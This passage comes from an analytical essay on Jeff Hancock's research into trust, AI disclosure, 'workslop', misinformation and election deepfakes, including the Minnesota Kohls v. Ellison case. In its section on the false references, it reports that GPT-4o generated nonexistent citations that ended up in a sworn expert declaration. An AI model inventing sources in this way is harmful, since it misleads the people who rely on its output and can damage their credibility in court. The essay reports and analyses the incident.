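Later research supports the first half of this dilemma. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people and found that those who disclosed AI use were trusted less, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. In a second University of Arizona article, they add that people are trusted even less if their AI use is exposed later.

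Those two findings allow a rough calculation of when hiding AI use preserves more trust than admitting it. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as an admission, hiding is better on average only when the chance of discovery is below one half. More generally, the chance has to be below the loss of trust from admitting divided by the loss from exposure. Better detection raises that chance, so it should make honesty more attractive even to people who care only about their reputation. Honesty would also become more attractive if the penalty for admitting AI use faded as more people used it, but Schilke and Reimann don't know whether it will.

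The penalty isn't universal either. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and Yang in which an AI label had no significant effect on how accurate or credible people found the content. In journalism, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) finds that only some kinds of disclosure lower readers' trust. These studies are about content, and people may be more sensitive about AI use in a message from a friend.

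Yet most of the people interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* (2026) saw another person's use of AI as a sign of effort. When one learned that her mother had asked a chatbot how to talk to her, she felt warmth rather than offence and almost cried. A few others called such use insincere, although they had all asked AI for this kind of advice themselves.

The review *Human 2.0?* suggests as an explanation that people object less to AI than to the idea that somebody has outsourced personal effort. The mother used AI to take more trouble over her daughter, whereas a person who has it write an apology seems to be taking less. Hancock and colleagues had raised the same worry in 2020 about automated birthday wishes.

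*Are you an AI?* (2026), a study of crisis counselling, found that when clients suspected they were talking to an AI, counsellors who acknowledged their doubts and offered reassurance had markedly better outcomes than those who avoided the subject. Some of this difference may be because better counsellors handle awkward questions better in general.

### Workslop

Hancock's research on "workslop", AI-generated work that looks polished but lacks substance, also focuses on effort. His laboratory and BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers, surveyed 1,150 American desk workers in August and September 2025. Hancock told Axios, for *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025), that the researchers had first noticed the problem when their friends, colleagues and relatives shared frustrating experiences.

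In BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI "workslop"*, 40% of respondents said they had received workslop in the past month, and they reported spending nearly two hours on each instance. About half of recipients thought the sender less creative, capable and reliable, and 42% thought them less trustworthy. Nearly a third were less willing to work with the sender again.

BetterUp gives the survey sample as 1,004 in its text and 1,150 in its graphic. It reports that 53% of respondents admit some of their own work may be workslop, while Axios reports that 18% of those using AI at work admitted sending poor AI content, probably in answer to a different question. BetterUp puts the cost at $186 a month per employee, or over $9 million a year for a company of 10,000, but the annual figure is correct only if the $186 applies to the roughly 40% of employees who received workslop.

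BetterUp sells a remedy for workslop, so it has an interest in a large estimate of the problem, though that doesn't make the survey wrong. Its infographic presents workslop as a leadership problem and adds, "That's what BetterUp is built for." A 2026 follow-up covered nearly 2,300 workers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and Hancock discussed the research on stage in Vancouver with BetterUp's chief scientist. BetterUp's article on the event ends by inviting readers to ask about coaching.

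Collins (2025), in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, points out that the survey had no question about what people would have received without AI. Colleagues produced plenty of bad reports before ChatGPT, and those who send workslop might otherwise have sent something worse. The survey also left out the good AI-assisted work that people received, so it cannot show that AI reduces productivity overall.

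The findings on trust have a similar weakness. The survey asked about work that respondents believed was AI-generated and that was unhelpful, poor or seemed to lack effort. Respondents who had received such work already thought it was bad, so it is unsurprising that many also thought less of the sender. They were also guessing that AI was involved. A fairer test would give people equally bad reports, tell half of them that AI was involved, and compare what they thought of the sender.

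Other research suggests the resentment is real. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents, or 18.9%, described AI as shifting work to the recipient. When senders didn't explain how they had handled the AI's output, recipients looked for traces of human attention and lost trust if they found none. Disclosure alone did not satisfy them. One respondent hated getting AI-generated documents with a note asking the reader to verify them, because the sender was leaving the checking to the reader.

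*The Fabricated Front* (2026), which draws on 1,250 interviews with professionals, warns that under badly designed disclosure rules, people will add the required notices but keep hiding their use of AI.

Another respondent in the co-worker study said that after receiving slop they would "be on guard for any future work from that person". This suspicion has a specific cause and is limited to one colleague, much as Levine's theory would predict. It is much narrower than the general loss of trust that Hancock was predicting by 2026.

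## Misinformation, elections and the Minnesota deepfake case

Hancock warned in 2023 that generative AI would make propaganda campaigns easier to run. Summarising a report by his colleague Renée DiResta, he told Stanford University that language models would let "bad actors" produce massive amounts of content cheaply, and perhaps develop new ways to persuade people on a large scale.

The prediction about cost has come true. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 fabricated news stories (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Some of the stories were good enough that legitimate news outlets published them. But making a story cheap to write and getting it into a real newspaper doesn't guarantee that many voters will read it.

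### How many people see misinformation

In *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2020 US election* (2023), Ryan Moore, Ross Dahlke and Hancock analysed 7.5 million website visits by 1,151 American adults. They estimated that 26.2% of Americans visited at least one untrustworthy site during the 2020 campaign, down from 44.3% in 2016. Older adults and conservatives were still the most likely to visit these sites. Facebook played a smaller part in leading people to them than in 2016.

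False stories did not become harder to write between the two elections, so the fall probably had more to do with how they reached readers. This weakens the argument from cost, since cheaper propaganda has little effect if it doesn't reach more readers. However, counting website visits misses false claims that people see in a social media feed without clicking or hear directly from a politician. Many Americans, for example, heard Donald Trump falsely claim that the 2020 election had been stolen.

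Hancock's laboratory has also tested whether training helps people recognize fake news. In *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience to fake news* (2022), Moore and Hancock studied an online course called MediaWise for Seniors. The 143 older adults who took it correctly judged 64% of news stories beforehand and 85% afterwards. A comparison group of 238 people who did not take it improved from 55% to 57%.

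The people who took the course started out better at the task than the people who didn't, so some of the gain may reflect who took it rather than what it taught. But the improvement is large, and they also became more likely to research a story before judging it. That habit should remain useful even if Hancock is right that people can no longer spot a fake by looking at it.

### The Minnesota law and Hancock's declaration

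A 2023 Minnesota law makes it a crime, in certain circumstances, to share a deepfake to harm a candidate or influence an election. The law applies to realistic deepfakes shared before an election without the candidate's consent, according to *Kohls v. Ellison*, a page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, whose lawyers are challenging the law. In 2024 the state extended the ban to the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and barred candidates convicted under the law from holding office.

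Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan", and Mary Franson, a state representative, sued in September 2024, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Kohls had made a parody campaign advert with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice.

The state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, defended the law with declarations from two experts, Hancock and Jevin West of the University of Washington. Hancock's is dated 1 November 2024, according to the law firm Dechert (2024). The plaintiffs' lawyers said both experts concluded that free speech is not enough to counteract deepfakes. This conclusion mattered to the state's case because a ban on political speech is harder to justify if opponents can undo the harm by exposing the fake.

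Hancock argued that deepfakes are hard to disbelieve because they reproduce a person's face and voice so well. He also wrote that people may struggle to recognise deepfakes even when they know they exist. Real research supports the second claim, including the 2026 experiment that recorded viewers' brain activity.

The claim about answering deepfakes with more speech is harder to assess. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) review studies in which fact-checks reliably reduced false beliefs but had little effect on how people felt about a candidate or planned to vote. This seems to support Hancock, since a voter might accept that a video was fake and still think less of its victim. But they also find that new information of any kind rarely changes political attitudes for long, so the deepfake may have done little damage in the first place.

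The plaintiffs also argued that the experts' earlier writings contradicted their declarations. Hancock's declaration is in some tension with his 2021 editorial with Bailenson, in which they expected people to become resilient to deepfakes. He could reasonably reply that a law is useful until that happens, or that deepfakes had improved faster than he expected.

### The false references

The plaintiffs' lawyers could not find one of the studies Hancock cited, "The Influence of Deepfake Videos on Political Attitudes and Behavior," which he had listed as appearing in a 2023 issue of the *Journal of Information Technology & Politics*. His link to it did not work, according to Law360's *Stanford AI Expert Reamed For Erroneous AI-Generated Brief*, and the plaintiffs told the court that the article did not exist. Two weeks after the date of the declaration, they asked the judge to exclude it.

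When Ellison's office contacted him, Hancock admitted that two of the articles he had cited did not exist and that he had named the wrong authors for a third. The second invented article was called "Deepfakes and the Illusion of Authenticity". He said he had used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help draft the declaration. He had left "cite" in his notes as a reminder to add references later. He believed that GPT-4o had responded by generating them, and he failed to check them.

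Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota excluded Hancock's testimony on 10 January 2025. In her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs' Motion to Exclude*, she accepted that he had made an innocent mistake, called his explanation plausible and did not object to his using AI for research. But he had signed a document containing false references under penalty of perjury, which she said "shatters his credibility with this Court". She found it particularly troubling that he had not run the references through checking software, as he normally does for his academic articles. She refused Ellison's request to file a corrected version.

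Provinzino did not decide whether Hancock's claims about deepfakes were true. Hancock stood by all of them, including those with invented references, but she wrote that the declaration would be unacceptable even if they were accurate. She admitted West's declaration, which covered many of the same topics, as background on deepfakes and their psychological effects.

An invented reference leaves a claim without the support its author said it had, though it does not show that the claim is false. Readers can still check Hancock's published experiments, which have their own data and, in most cases, co-authors, but they have less reason to accept a statement because he made it as an expert. The reminders in his notes suggest that he wrote at least two claims before he had a source for them in front of him. Many academics work this way, but it makes it easy to look only for studies that support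 the claim.

The mistake fits Hancock's own account of trust. Ellison's lawyers said they did not know that any of the references were false. They had little cause to doubt a Stanford professor they had chosen, while the plaintiffs' lawyers had good reason to look for errors. Provinzino suggested that lawyers may now have to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and how they checked its output.

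### Where the law stands

On the same day that Minnesota lost Hancock's testimony, Provinzino ruled in the state's favour, declining to block the law while the case continued. Her reasons had little to do with the psychology of deepfakes. She found that the law did not cover Kohls's videos, because he had labelled them as parody. Franson was entitled to sue because she had shared an unlabelled copy that Elon Musk posted, but she had waited too long, having known about the law since she voted for it in 2023.

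A federal appeals court upheld the decision on 9 February 2026, and a month later the plaintiffs asked for a rehearing by the full court. The rulings left the law in force without settling whether it is constitutional. In *Court Denies Preliminary Injunction Against Minnesota's Anti-“Deepfakes” Law*, the law professor Eric Goldman criticised Provinzino for not engaging with an earlier decision that blocked a similar law in California. Musk's company X Corp. has also sued. According to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*, Ellison argues that the company has not shown a credible threat of prosecution.

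Judges have tended to rule against similar laws when deciding the free speech question itself. R Street Institute's *AI and elections* reports that a federal court struck down California's ban on deceptive election deepfakes. Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* that a federal judge ruled in September 2026 in favour of a political action committee accused of breaking Montana's law. The more common approach is to require a label on deceptive AI-made material, and most of those laws had not been challenged when R Street reviewed them.

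Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026) report in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* that 31 states had election deepfake laws by November 2026. They argue that a liar can get around a law aimed at a particular technology by telling the same lie with another tool, while a broader law might cover ordinary video editing. They propose punishing narrow kinds of deception whatever the tool. This is closer to Hancock's definition of deception, which depends on intent, but courts would still have to decide what a person sharing a doubtful video believed about it.

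### The elections of 2024 and 2026

Simon and Altay think people have overestimated AI's influence on elections. They argue that the disaster many predicted for 2024 did not happen, and that politicians' willingness to lie mattered far more than deepfakes.

They mainly argue that changing votes is difficult with any technology. American campaigns spent more than $15 billion in the 2024 election cycle, yet research suggests that most political advertising has little effect. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in general elections and found an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose. In another experiment, researchers removed political adverts from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 election and detected no effect on turnout, opinions of the candidates or whether people thought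 the election was legitimate.

This is a strong argument against the idea that more propaganda automatically means more converts. It applies less to a fake recording, released on the eve of the vote, that appears to show a candidate taking a bribe. Ordinary adverts mostly repeat what voters already know, but a fake scandal gives them something new and leaves little time to correct it. Even if the average effect is near zero, a rare fake could matter in a very close race.

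The best-known American deepfake of 2024 was a January robocall that imitated Joe Biden's voice. A New Orleans street magician said he had made the audio in 20 minutes for $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. The political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. The robocall stood out partly because nobody repeated it. Two of the biggest false stories of that autumn, about immigrants eating pets and about the government's response to hurricanes, did not depend on AI.

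PolitiFact also quotes a researcher named Schiff, who thought deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring up hostility between the parties and reinforcing misleading views of candidates. These effects would not show up in a count of changed votes, since they occur mostly among people who already dislike the candidate.

Campaigns used far more AI in 2026. They spent $137 million on AI-generated adverts, according to Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). It quotes the New York Times as saying that Republican campaigns and their allies made more than 80% of the adverts. In October, Dale Leal wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026) that there were more than 200 such adverts and that their effect was still unknown.

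One advert shows why it is hard to count how many people deepfakes mislead. The Republicans' Senate campaign committee made a video of James Talarico, a Democratic candidate in Texas, appearing to read out his old social media posts. According to The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*, he wrote the posts but never filmed the video, in which he also seems to admire his own words. The advert carried the label "AI-generated". A viewer could learn what Talarico once wrote but be misled about how he talks about it now.

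Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, cites a field report on AI in the midterms from Harvard's Ash Center, which studies democracy. As of late October, the report had found "no standout stories of deepfakes significantly misleading a particular segment of voters". Kotran had earlier warned that deepfakes could set off a series of crises, and he took the finding as a sign that he had missed something.

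The finding supports Simon and Altay, but it stops before election day, so it cannot cover fakes from the last days of the campaign or the disputes after the vote. It also depends on somebody noticing the fakes, and one that fools a few thousand people in a private group may never make the news the way a crude fake exposed by journalists does.

Hancock also predicted in 2023 that AI might make new kinds of persuasion possible. This is harder to test with evidence about adverts, because a chatbot can answer a voter's particular objections and a television advert cannot. But *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the election. People who ask AI about politics mostly want facts, such as the date of the election, rather than advice on whom to vote for.

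Chatbots' answers to questions about voting have become fairly reliable. In 2023 Hancock said that the best systems were accurate 50% or 70% of the time, though he expected this to change. Bode and Groome report an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton in which most answers about when, where and how to vote, and who may vote, were accurate about 92–95% of the time. Accuracy was lower in Spanish. When Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center tested chatbots, they consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own. Voters who ask a chatbot whether a suspicious video is real may therefore get a poor answer.

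### How a loss of trust would show up

Hancock's later worry leads to an objection to all these counts, because a deepfake that fools nobody can still make people doubt the next genuine video. A count of misled voters would miss that harm. The Atlantic Council (2024) describes a similar case from 2024, in which people dismissed real photographs of a crowd at a Harris rally as AI-generated.

Bode and Groome report survey research in which election officials' main concerns were inaccurate AI-generated content and its effect on public trust in elections. Powers Gardner and Cleland say officials now worry less about fake candidate adverts than about fake evidence of fraud. They cite a report by Los Angeles County's registrar that people used AI during California's June primary to alter public footage of ballot counting to support claims of fraud.

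This differs from the problem Hancock predicted. Someone whose truth default is working as usual may trust an altered video of ballot counting too readily and stop trusting elections as a result. A survey showing lower trust in elections would therefore not be enough to determine whether people had become more sceptical of what they see or had believed a fake.

Surveys about AI don't settle the matter either. In March 2026, 85% of Americans thought AI-generated political content would spread misinformation about the midterms, according to a Marist survey cited in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. But many of them may expect only other people to be fooled. Simon and Altay point out that people generally think the media influences others more easily than it influences them.

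A better test would show people both genuine and fake clips and record how often they believe each kind. Suppose viewers believe 80 of 100 genuine clips and 50 of 100 fakes before a campaign full of deepfakes, and 60 genuine clips and 30 fakes after it. They are right about 65% of the clips both times, so a study that reported only accuracy would find no change, and one that counted only people fooled by fakes would find an improvement. The loss of trust appears only in the fall from 80 to 60 for genuine clips.

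Researchers would have to repeat the test over several years, preferably without telling participants that it was about deepfakes, since being asked about them makes people suspicious. They could also measure how quickly voters act on a genuine video from election officials about a change of polling place, comparing voters in areas with many AI-made adverts with similar voters elsewhere. They should compare supporters of the winning and losing parties separately, because people whose party has just lost an election often trust it less anyway.

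Even a clear fall in trust would not show that deepfakes had caused it. Simon and Altay warn that alarming talk about AI and elections could itself reduce people's trust in democracy and satisfaction with it. Hancock's prediction also depends on worry about AI, which people can pick up from news reports and expert warnings without seeing a deepfake. Researchers could separate the two causes by randomly assigning people to see deepfakes, only warnings about them, or neither, and then testing how readily each group believes genuine footage.
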